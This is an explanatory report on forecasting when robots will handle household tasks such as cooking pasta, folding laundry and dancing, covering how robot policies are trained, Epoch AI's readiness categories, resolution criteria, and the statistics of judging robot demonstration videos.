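# Forecasting whether robots will soon do physical tasks they fail at today

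## The question, and how robots learn tasks today

Robots have done useful physical work for decades, most of it in factories. About five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A typical one repeats a programmed motion in a place that engineers arranged around it, making the same weld in the same spot all day. This approach does not work for household chores, because kitchens differ in layout and a shirt rarely comes out of the basket in the same shape twice. Robots still fail at many chores that people do without thinking. Forecasters disagree on whether these failures will last a few more years or decades.

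As of autumn 2026, no developer appears to have shown a robot that can enter a kitchen it has never been in, find a pot, pasta and sauce ingredients, and put a cooked dish on the table. How likely is it that a robot can do this chore by the end of 2029? The answer depends partly on how strictly one reads "can", which the next section covers.

Machines can already cook pasta. A restaurant machine called Al Dente prepares it in four to five minutes, according to Horecatrends' *Next Robot launches ‘Al Dente’* (2025), but its makers built it around that one job. Machines with arms have also cooked. China Daily's *Ningbo pioneers smart home living with robot chefs* (2026) describes a humanoid robot named Cook that completed a 22-step dish in a live showing, from opening the fridge to plating the food. Shen and Du's *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026)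 reports that a household robot made a simpler meal in a model apartment in Wuhan, fetching bread and heating fried chicken in a microwave in under eight minutes.

Unfamiliar conditions are the main difficulty. China Daily's *Robot chefs bring intuition to the mix* reports that one developer's cooking model is over 99% accurate on the dishes it trained on and about 77% accurate when the ingredients are new to it. Researchers from Stanford and Caltech asked a humanoid robot to throw out spoiled milk, collect coffee bags and fetch medicine from a drawer in a kitchen it had not seen before, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choosing the actions. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the team has so far shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen.

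### Why easy chores are hard to automate

Roboticists call grasping, moving and changing objects *manipulation*, to distinguish it from walking, driving or balancing. Cooking and laundry are almost entirely manipulation. One reason to forecast dancing separately is that it involves hardly any.

Manipulation is also the standard example of roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find hard, like chess or calculus, tend to be easier to automate than tasks they find easy, like picking up a chess piece. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) illustrates it with the computer that beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move its pieces. Language models can now solve mathematics olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but they cannot write down the answers with a pencil.

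The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never needed calculus, so the human brain handles objects with little conscious effort, and people wrongly assume that the task is easy. Physical Intelligence, a US company that builds general-purpose control models for robots, adds that a programmer can write down only what somebody can put into words, and nobody can put into words how an arm should move to scrub a greasy pan, just as a violinist can't teach the violin by written instructions. Machine learning avoids this problem because a model can learn a skill from recorded behaviour without anyone having to describe it. But language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote for one another, which doesn't include instructions for actions like holding a sponge. On this reading of the paradox, physical skill is hard to automate because so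 little of it is recorded in a form that a model can train on.

This reading suits a company whose business is collecting such data and training on it, but it leaves out the limits of robot hardware. Human hands have skin that senses temperature, texture and moisture, as the roboticist Danica Kragic points out in Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, and robot grippers are much less versatile. More recordings will not give a robot a sense it lacks. Physical Intelligence itself ran into a hardware limit when it tried to have a robot turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Still, if data is the main shortage, when a robot will be able to cook depends heavily on how fast developers can gather data and how much each new chore requires.

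### From recordings to movements

A developer who wants a robot to fold laundry can write out the motions in advance. This sometimes works for a T-shirt lying flat on a table, but it fails on a heap of washing because the cloth crumples differently each time and shifts during the fold. Knowable Magazine describes a 2024 comparison of methods on the simplest case, folding a rectangular cloth in half, with a score of 1 for perfect overlap. A method that fixed the movement beforehand scored 0.41, while one that kept checking the cloth and correcting its path scored 0.83.

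So developers now train the robot instead, usually by having a person steer it through the chore by remote control, or *teleoperation*, while its cameras and sensors record what happens. Each recorded performance is one *training example*. The person then repeats the chore with another shirt. The early efforts were laborious. Google built three test kitchens, where workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 performances of picking things up and putting them in drawers (Lee 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Stanford's Mobile ALOHA, which drew wide attention in 2024 by sautéing shrimp, also relied on teleoperation (Hickman 2024, *Meet the robot that can sauté shrimp*).

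The developer then trains a model to copy the recorded movements. For each recorded moment, the model receives the camera image and the instruction ("fold the shirt") and produces a movement. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its movements are close, on average, to those the person made. The trained model is called a *policy*, which Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* defines as something that maps inputs (sensor data, the robot's state, instructions) to robot actions.

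Lee describes how RT-2, the model Google announced in July 2023, controlled a robot arm. The model took in one image and a question about what the robot should do next, then output a short string of numbers specifying the gripper's target position, its angle, and how far to open or close it. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image and produced the next string. A simple task could take dozens of these rounds. Newer policies typically produce a short series of movements from each image rather than just one. The policy in Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) sends motor commands up to 50 times a second. Because each series starts from a new image of the cloth, a robot can respond when a sleeve slips.

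Copying works best where the situation resembles the recordings, so a developer who started from nothing would need a vast number of examples for every chore, every robot and every type of garment. With pretraining, the developer needs fewer. The developer takes a model already trained on text and images from the web and trains it further on recordings of many tasks and many robots. The result is called a *robot foundation model*. The developer then trains it on examples of one task, such as laundry, which is called *fine-tuning*. For π0, the company used a web-trained model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), public robot datasets, and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot.

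Web data gives the policy knowledge of what things are. RT-2, for example, could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift even though she did not appear in the robot recordings. But web data does not seem to supply physical skill. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tried its latest model on chores that an outsider, Benjie Holson, had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", including washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. Most tasks took under nine hours of new recordings each. The fine-tuned policies completed the whole task in 52% of attempts on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary model of text and images, with no pretraining on robot data, and that model completed none of the tasks.

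Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran a comparison that better isolates the effect of pretraining. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company trained two policies on identical recordings of household chores. One started from random numbers and the other from a model pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of data on human behaviour. In homes and with objects that neither had trained on, the policy without pretraining succeeded in 9% of trials and the pretrained one in 56%. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without help. These are Figure's own numbers and have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Both companies have an interest in the result,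 but they used different robots and different kinds of pretraining data, and each found that broad physical data took its robots from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time.

It is harder to say how much of this data exists. In the 2025 podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel that the company had roughly 10 to 100 times less robot data than the datasets behind models of text and images. He added that nobody knows how much robots will need. Filming people is one way to close the gap. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* cites Figure's claim that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, from a phone app and wearable cameras, which would come to some 50,000 hours a day. But a film of someone folding a towel contains no motor commands, and Figure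 still fine-tunes its model on separate data for each chore.

A policy can also improve through practice. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot attempts the task by itself, a person or a program scores whether it succeeded, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced a version of this in November 2025 to raise success rates and speed. By April 2026 it had used the experience from that practice to train a single general model. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this model folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes as reliably as the specialist policies that had practised each task. Levine argues that chores suit this method because mistakes are visible and usually do little harm. A bad fold is obvious, for example, and the robot can try again. The argument applies less well to tasks such as draining a pot of boiling water, where it is harder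 to try again after a mistake.

Developers can also train a policy in simulation, where a program imitates the physics of a room and the robot can practice many versions of a task without breaking anything. Google DeepMind used thousands of simulated scenes for its latest robot model, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Simulated objects never behave quite like real ones, which researchers call the reality gap. The gap is large for clothing because the usual models of cloth miss much of how it crumples.

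In practice, developers repeat these steps in a cycle. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service in October 2026 that lets other companies upload recordings of their own task, fine-tune Physical Intelligence's model on them and run the result on their own robots. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, gives laundry as an example of the cycle. If the robot often fails to grasp a garment, the developer records more examples of that grasp and trains the model again. The customer still has to check the robot on site and deal with its failures.

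To cook in an unfamiliar kitchen without first being retrained, a robot would need *transfer*, the ability to do a task with objects, in places or in versions that were not in its training data. In the nearest published attempt, Physical Intelligence told a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no recordings. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the task step by step. After several such sessions, the company fine-tuned the part of the system that plans the steps, and the robot could then work through them without a coach or any new teleoperation. When the company later searched its training data, it found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. If the result extends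 to other appliances, teaching a robot a new dish could take an afternoon of talking instead of days of teleoperation, although loading an air fryer is only a small part of making dinner.

### Starting from past cases

Knowing how robots are trained does not give forecasters a probability for 2029, so they often start from similar past cases. Suppose a builder promises a new bathroom in four weeks. The owner asks about the builder's last twenty bathrooms and learns that six were ready on time. Those twenty jobs are her *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting probability. The share that finished on time, 30%, is the *base rate*. She can then adjust it, for example upwards if the tiles have already arrived. Choosing the class can be difficult. If five of the twenty bathrooms were in old houses like hers, and one of those five was on time, using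 only those five would make her starting probability 20%.

The same choice came up when Patel pressed Levine for a date. Levine said five years was a good median for a robot that runs a household by itself, and he compared robots to coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and took on larger jobs as they improved. Patel asked why robots would not go the way of self-driving cars. Claude Code, an agent that writes software, came five years after GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose potential Lee says was already clear to specialists. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, but driverless cars were not in regular service until well over ten years later. A forecaster who compares the pasta question to language models therefore starts from a fairly high probability for 2029, while a comparison to self-driving cars gives a low one.

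## What it means for a physical task to be solved

People call a physical task "solved" at several different stages, so two forecasters could give the pasta question 80% and 10% and still expect the same future. One might be thinking of a robot that cooks pasta once on camera, and the other of a robot that people can buy, take home and leave to cook unsupervised. Between those stages, a robot might cook the dish fifty times in its developer's laboratory and rarely fail. It might then manage with unfamiliar pots in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a company might try it out in a few dozen homes. Selling it for more than it costs to build and support is a further step.

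### Epoch AI's five categories

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published a scale for sorting such claims in February 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and assigned each task to one of five categories. They judged each task by the robot that does it best, whether a humanoid or a pair of arms on a table, and considered only what robots do without human control.

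| Category | What it requires | Examples, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core skills remain unproven even in controlled settings | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
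| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

Rivière and Denain looked at four dimensions to choose a category. Reliability covers how often the robot succeeds and how it fails. Speed compares the robot with a person doing the same job. Cost includes the price of the robot and any limits on how it can operate. Transfer is how well the robot's ability carries over to new objects and surroundings.

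How much each dimension matters depends on the customer. Warehouse picking has to be more than 99% reliable, but the owner can arrange the building around the robot. A home robot can spend half an hour on the laundry and still save its owner time, but not if it needs retraining for every new duvet. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck and advise against assuming it unless a developer has explicitly shown it.

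The category also depends on how one describes the task. The laundry task excludes garments that need unbuttoning before folding. The cooking task requires the robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to be able to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten examples. The laundry task doesn't require a robot to learn a new type of garment that quickly. Part of the gap between laundry and cooking in the table therefore comes from the descriptions, and a forecaster who drops the recipe-learning requirement should expect cooking to move up the scale sooner.

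### Laundry

Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed on 95% of t-shirts and shorts and on 75% of harder items such as jeans. If these are rates per garment and failures are independent, a load of 20 t-shirts contains one bad fold on average, and only about one load in three contains none. The owner may therefore have to check every load, even though 95% looks close to perfect. Out of 20 pairs of jeans, an average of five would need refolding.

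Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, has reported higher success rates on easier items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In a later commercial deployment at Monster Laundry, Dyna's technology folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. Rivière and Denain call Dyna's record the strongest evidence of sustained real-world operation, but they left laundry in the "validated in lab" category because towels and napkins are nearly all alike and no company had yet used a robot commercially on the full range of ordinary clothes. The companies reported these success rates themselves, and Epoch AI collected them but did not repeat the tests.

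Robots are still slower than people at folding. Dyna's robots reached roughly 60% of human speed on napkins. Physical Intelligence's and Figure's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold simple items like towels, and Physical Intelligence's take at least ten times as long to fold jeans. There is some evidence that folding skills transfer to new items and places. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model can fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Dyna's robots have folded in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, and have handled unfamiliar garments, though apparently no new types of garment.

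Much of the progress during 2026 was in folding towels. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that Gobano Robotics, a French startup, claims its robot folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Two companies have now reported success rates above 99% on flat, uniform items. Apparently no outsider has confirmed either figure, but having two similar reports makes it harder to attribute the result to one company counting successes too generously.

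On 29 September 2026, Dyna announced Taku, a wheeled robot with two arms that operates washers and dryers as well as folding laundry. In World Journal's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人* (2026), the company says Taku can work through the whole process by itself for up to an hour. One cycle involves about 79 steps and 13 decisions, such as whether to stop folding when a dryer finishes.

So many steps require high reliability. If any error ended the run, a robot that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete all 79 steps less than half the time. Dyna addresses this by having Taku recover from errors. Taku presses a button again if the first press fails, and picks up towels it drops. The longest run Dyna claims is an hour, but that maximum doesn't show how often the robot gets that far.

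Mixed clothing is harder to fold, and robots still need human help with it. Weave Robotics, a San Francisco company, runs folding robots in a local laundromat on Physical Intelligence's models. The robots fold t-shirts, long sleeves, shorts and trousers in many sizes and fabrics, and remote specialists step in when a fold is not presentable. In Physical Intelligence (2026), a February post on customers' use of its models, Weave reported that adding its own recordings to the pretraining data cut interventions per load by 50% and missed grasps by 42%. Both companies sell products that depend on this result.

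Weave also measures autonomy as a share of total working time, which is easy to confuse with a success rate. If a robot takes an hour to do a load of laundry and is autonomous for 95% of that time, people steer it for the other three minutes. Weave's remote corrections last 5 to 10 seconds each, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, so three minutes would mean 18 to 36 corrections in one load. The owner would find a neat pile of clothes with or without those corrections, but they matter a great deal for a forecast about what robots can do by themselves.

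### Cooking

When Rivière and Denain assessed cooking for Epoch AI, they found isolated skills rather than a comparable run of successes. Zippy, a pair of robotic arms, cooks meat on a griddle for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, but people peel and cut the ingredients beforehand. Other robots had made a peanut butter sandwich, an omelette or sautéed shrimp. Apart from specialised machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had used its existing skills to learn new recipes from a few examples.

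Rivière and Denain attribute the difficulty of cooking to timing, since a cook cannot undo an overcooked dish, and to the variety of kitchens. The worst cooking failures are also more dangerous than a badly folded shirt. Speed was not the problem. One robot took 2.5 times as long as a person to make the sandwich, and Zippy works at roughly 60% of human speed.

Part of this assessment is out of date. The humanoid that completed a 22-step dish in a live demonstration and the household robot that heated chicken in a Wuhan apartment both went well beyond a single skill. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports Dyna's claim that Taku can chop vegetables. A robot that prepares one familiar dish in a familiar kitchen now seems to fit "significant limits in lab" better than "early research stage".

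In the late summer of 2026, the robotics startup Generalist said that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI, another startup, said that its S1 model could do so after a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes (Understanding AI, 2026). Learning new recipes this way would more than satisfy Epoch AI's limit of ten examples, but no company appears to have shown it. Frying an egg sunny-side up, one of the challenges that Benjie Holson added in January 2026, still had no announced solution when the newsletter Understanding AI checked in September.

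A pasta dinner also takes longer than most of what robots now do. According to Understanding AI, the most impressive demonstrations involve jobs that take a person a few minutes at most. Physical Intelligence's most recent model has a memory of up to 15 minutes of what it has done, and a cook who starts the sauce while the water heats and comes back to drain the pasta may need to remember most of a span that long.

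### Dancing

Epoch AI did not assess dancing, so we have to apply the categories ourselves. The best-known evidence comes from China's Spring Festival Gala. In 2025, humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree walked stiffly across the stage and waved handkerchiefs. A year later, they performed a synchronised martial arts routine with human performers that included spins, jumps and backflips. Understanding AI reports that nobody was controlling the robots remotely.

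A routine on a prepared stage requires much less transfer than a chore, partly because the floor stays still. The commercial test is also easier, because customers want the dance itself, while a folding robot has to get from a demonstration to a useful service. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog, relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, with only a few thousand working and most of the rest bought for entertainment. This is one executive's estimate, and it does not separate dancing from other entertainment. It still suggests a paying market, so rehearsed dancing probably counts as at least a pilot deployment.

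The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, give more evidence of what robot bodies can do. Reports differ on the fastest 100-metre time. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day, and that the phone maker Honor claimed 9.32 seconds in an earlier trial. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 8.86 seconds, which could come from a later race in the five-day event, but it also misstates Usain Bolt's record by a hundredth of a second. The safest figure is 9.39, which beats Bolt's 9.58. The fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20 seconds.

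Sprinting shows how quickly legged robots improved in a year, but it is weak evidence that they can keep rhythm or move safely near people. To be open, a forecasting question about dancing has to require more than a rehearsed routine. The robot could improvise to music it has not heard before, or dance with a human partner, which would involve grip and contact forces and so some of the difficulties of manipulation.

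Dancing all evening without a break would be another such test. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, still overheats. A robotics analyst quoted by Understanding AI says it can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten minutes.

### Home robots on sale

A company can sell a home robot before the robot can do chores alone, as long as a person helps it remotely. So the fact that several companies now take orders for home robots doesn't show that household chores are solved.

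Weave's first product for the home, Isaac 0, is a stationary robot that folds clothes the owner leaves on a table. A load takes 30 to 90 minutes, and Weave says the robot uses "a blend of autonomy and teleoperation", according to New Atlas. It can fold t-shirts, sweaters, trousers and towels but not large blankets or bed sheets, according to eWeek. Epoch AI's list of basic laundry includes bed sheets, so Isaac 0 does not cover the whole task even with remote help.

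Its successor, Isaac 1, moves on wheels and has grippers without fingers. It costs $7,999 (Popa, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, 2026), or customers can pay $449 a month. Weave opened preorders in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026, which also gives the monthly price). The robot is also meant to make beds and tidy rooms. It works mostly by itself, with remote assistance when needed, according to the trade guide Humanoid.Guide. Preorders show that people want such a robot, but how well it works in their homes will be known only after delivery. Weave had earlier promised, in its listing with the startup investor Y Combinator, to deliver a robot called Isaac in the fall of 2025.

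The best-known rival is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000. When 1X announced a new factory in California in April 2026, it said it had sold its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots in five days and planned to start shipping to customers in 2026 (1X, 2026). In September, Understanding AI reported that NEO was still planned to arrive in homes at the end of the year.

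NEO will do only basic tasks on its own when its first owners receive it, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For other tasks, owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset. Cooking is blocked entirely at first. In an early press trial, NEO took two minutes to fold one garment, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

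A person was controlling NEO throughout that trial, so the slow folding suggests a limit in the robot's body or the controls rather than in its policy. A better-trained model might move the robot faster than a person with a headset can, but the trial gives no reason to assume that better training alone would be enough.

Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for humanoid robots that clean homes in San Francisco, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the company had extended the service to Los Angeles by December. Each robot has its own human operator, who decides when to let it work alone and when to take over. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says that today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself.

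The amount of human help seems to vary with the chore. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which relays a Reuters report, lists vacuuming, mopping and cleaning surfaces among the tasks the robot does itself. The robot needs the operator's help to make a bed, fill the dishwasher or scrub a bath. One customer thought it wiped a surface fairly well but did worse on the bath.

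Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that these machines can clean a house anywhere near well enough to be useful. He considers even wiping counters very difficult for robots, while Koch calls it "pretty doable". Settling that disagreement would require knowing what the robot did while the operator was not controlling it. A customer's satisfaction is not enough, because the customer pays for the work of the robot and operator together.

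Tau's prices also show that a pilot can be far from profitable. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so at $30 an hour it would have to clean for almost 1,700 hours to bring in that much, before Tau paid the operator. Tau usually sends two robots to a home. If the price covers both, each robot would need twice as many hours, and Tau takes in $15 for each hour an operator works. Human cleaners in the city charge an average of $85 an hour, according to the Angi figures in Newsit. Tau may still find the service worthwhile for the data it collects, since its co-founder says that more data improves the model. In that case, the pilot would be partly a way to train robots, and its low price would be weak evidence that robot cleaning is cheap.

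Other companies' sales figures are just as hard to interpret. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to Nexithon Technologies, it had reported revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales for the first half of the year. The startup Tuesday Labs plans to charge $20,000 for a home robot called Voxel. Understanding Robots' *This startup thinks home robots need a personality* described the robot as charming at its launch but noted that the company had shown it doing little or no useful work. Voxel would still count toward a forecasting question that resolves on whether a home robot is on sale.

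### Two questions about folding laundry

A forecaster makes a forecast checkable by writing *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Either of the two sets below could be used for the question "Will a robot fold laundry?" The garments and speed limit in the strict set come from Epoch AI's description of the task.

| | Loose criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
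| Deadline | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2029 |
| Items | At least 1,000 of one kind, such as towels | Mixed loads of at least 20 household items, including trousers, sweaters and bed sheets |
| Place | Any paying customer's site | At least 20 homes absent from the training data |
| Human help | Permitted | Nobody steers or corrects the robot |
| Success rate | At least 95% of items accepted | At least 90% of items need no refolding |
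| Speed | No limit | At most ten times as long as a person takes |
| Evidence | The developer's own figures | A test by someone independent of the developer |

Dyna met the loose criteria. Its towel figures cover three months and appeared in Epoch AI's report of 10 February 2026, so the work must have begun by about 10 November 2025, at least seven weeks before the deadline at the end of December. Dyna averaged more than 2,000 towels a day over the three months, so even a very slow start would have taken the total past 1,000 by the deadline. Of all the towels, 99% were accepted, well above the required 95%.

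The strict criteria remain unmet, though the nearest results each satisfy some of them. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, but the company ran the test itself, in only one home. Weave's robots fold mixed clothes for real customers, but remote specialists correct them. Dyna and Gobano report more than the required reliability, but only on towels and napkins. No developer appears to have combined these results in one robot, and folding jeans alone may be too slow to meet the speed requirement.

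The 90% threshold is based on what consumers would buy, not on a natural boundary in robotics. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. They note that an American household pays $175 on average for a professional cleaner's visit, so a household that pays for weekly visits would recover the robot's price in around two years. A buyer who minds refolding two of every 20 items would want a higher threshold, and a forecast using that threshold should give a lower probability.

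Small changes to the other conditions could matter even more. If the strict criteria permitted one minute of remote correction per load, Weave's approach might satisfy them years before a robot could manage without any help. Requiring an independent test, on the other hand, makes a "yes" less likely. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots is expensive because it takes either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and with real hardware somebody has to reset the scene. The question could therefore resolve "no" in 2029 because nobody paid for trials in 20 homes, even if a robot could have passed. A forecaster can separately estimate the chance that such a robot exists and the chance that somebody tests it in time.

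The pasta question needs similar decisions. One usable version would be whether, by 31 December 2029, a robot has cooked pasta with sauce and served it in at least eight of ten kitchens absent from its training data, with an independent observer present. Nobody may steer the robot or talk it through the steps. Without the rule against talking, a robot could pass because someone coached it, since π0.7 did far better with the air fryer once a person told it what to do next.

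## What a single demonstration shows

Forecasters will probably see a video of a robot cooking pasta in one kitchen well before anyone tests a robot in ten unfamiliar ones. If the video is genuine, it proves that the task is possible for that robot, with those pots, in that room. That can settle some doubts, such as whether the gripper can hold a full colander. But it gives little information about the robot's success rate, which determines the answer to the pasta question.

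### Takes and attempts

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time and its developer films ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the developer has about an 89% chance of filming at least one success. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred.

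How far such a video should move a forecast depends heavily on how many takes the developer filmed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a robot's success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. If the developer announces a single live attempt and it works, the forecaster should now put about 82% on the higher rate, because success was 4.5 times as likely at that rate. If the developer instead films ten takes and publishes the best one, a good video is practically certain at the higher rate, but it is also 89% likely at the lower one. The forecaster should then move only from 50% to 53%, even though the two videos could look identical.

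A success on a single attempt is weak evidence, even when it is reported honestly. Statisticians usually rule out a success rate only if it would make such a good result less than 5% likely. A robot with a true success rate of 5% has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try, so one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%.

An unbroken run of successes narrows the range slowly. If the robot fails a fraction *f* of the time, it gets through *n* attempts without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact values are:

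| Attempts, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A robot that folds 20 shirts perfectly might still spoil one in seven over the long run. A warehouse operator who needs 99% reliability would want to see about 300 picks in a row without a failure.

### Many steps in a row

Most chores have many steps, and a video of a robot doing one step can make the whole chore look closer to being automated than it is. If making dinner takes 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes all 20 only 36% of the time. To finish nine dinners out of ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

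Retrying failed steps makes the robot much more likely to complete the dinner. If it notices every error and can retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success, it completes the dinner 95% of the time. If three of the 20 steps can't be retried, such as draining the pasta, its success rate drops to 82%. Dyna's laundry robot also relies on retries.

These figures assume that an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more likely, which is probably wrong for kitchens. Suppose the robot never fails in the easier half of kitchens and succeeds at each step 90% of the time in the harder half. Its average per step is still 95%, but it now completes 56% of dinners instead of 36%. It completes every dinner in the easier kitchens but only 12% in the harder ones. An honest video from an easier kitchen would therefore mislead anyone who has a harder one.

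### How a showing can overstate ability

The best-known case of undisclosed remote control is Tesla's event near Los Angeles in October 2024, where its Optimus humanoids poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cites unnamed people who said employees elsewhere were overseeing many of these interactions, though the robots walked by themselves. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. He did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks, and Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled". In one video, however, a robot bartender acknowledges human help.

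The event still gave some evidence about the hardware. Understanding AI concludes that the robot's body was good enough to tend a bar and its software was not. That conclusion is useful to a forecaster who thinks hands and motors are the main obstacle, but the event shows almost nothing about what the robot can do on its own.

Viewers now suspect teleoperation even where nobody has shown it. In December 2025 an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports speculation that a remote operator had been taking off a headset, but the cause is unknown. When Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages in May 2026, some viewers took a hand gesture as a sign of human control. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, denied any teleoperation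 in Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), saying the robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns for packages. Viewers can check whether the movement repeats, but repetition would not rule out a remote operator. An independent observer with access to the robot's control system could determine whether someone was controlling it.

A sped-up video is easier to detect if the developer states the factor or a person appears in the frame. Rivière and Denain found that videos of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times real speed. The startup Skild AI varied the speed within its video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so the robot's true pace is hard to judge. Rivière and Denain estimate that it was at least three times slower than a person.

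Rivière and Denain describe most robot demonstrations as short, heavily edited clips, and a cut can hide a failed grasp, a long pause or somebody putting a dropped object back. Skild AI claims to have taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of training examples, but it has released very little footage of the result. A developer can also leave out the harder parts of a chore. Tesla showed Optimus picking up a rubbish bag, opening an outdoor bin and dropping the bag in. The robot did not pull the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or carry it outside.

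The choice of objects can make a task much easier. A robot at Berkeley helps assemble a simple IKEA shelf, but it works with only one type of plank, the last plank has handles built for the purpose, and a person does all the screwing. Figure's robot loads glasses, bowls and plates into a dishwasher, but not forks or knives. In Physical Intelligence's laundry videos, someone has already buttoned the shirts. These videos are still informative if the viewer knows what the robot was given, but "assembles furniture" and "loads the dishwasher" are misleading descriptions of them.

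A developer can also train the robot on the same scene it later films. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox, it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain take this as a sign that the company had trained it on those locks. The robot might fail on a different lock, and the video cannot show whether it would.

Even small changes can affect whether a robot succeeds. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of eight from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If the policy still had a 65% success rate, it would fail all eight attempts about once in 4,400 sets of eight, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the drop.

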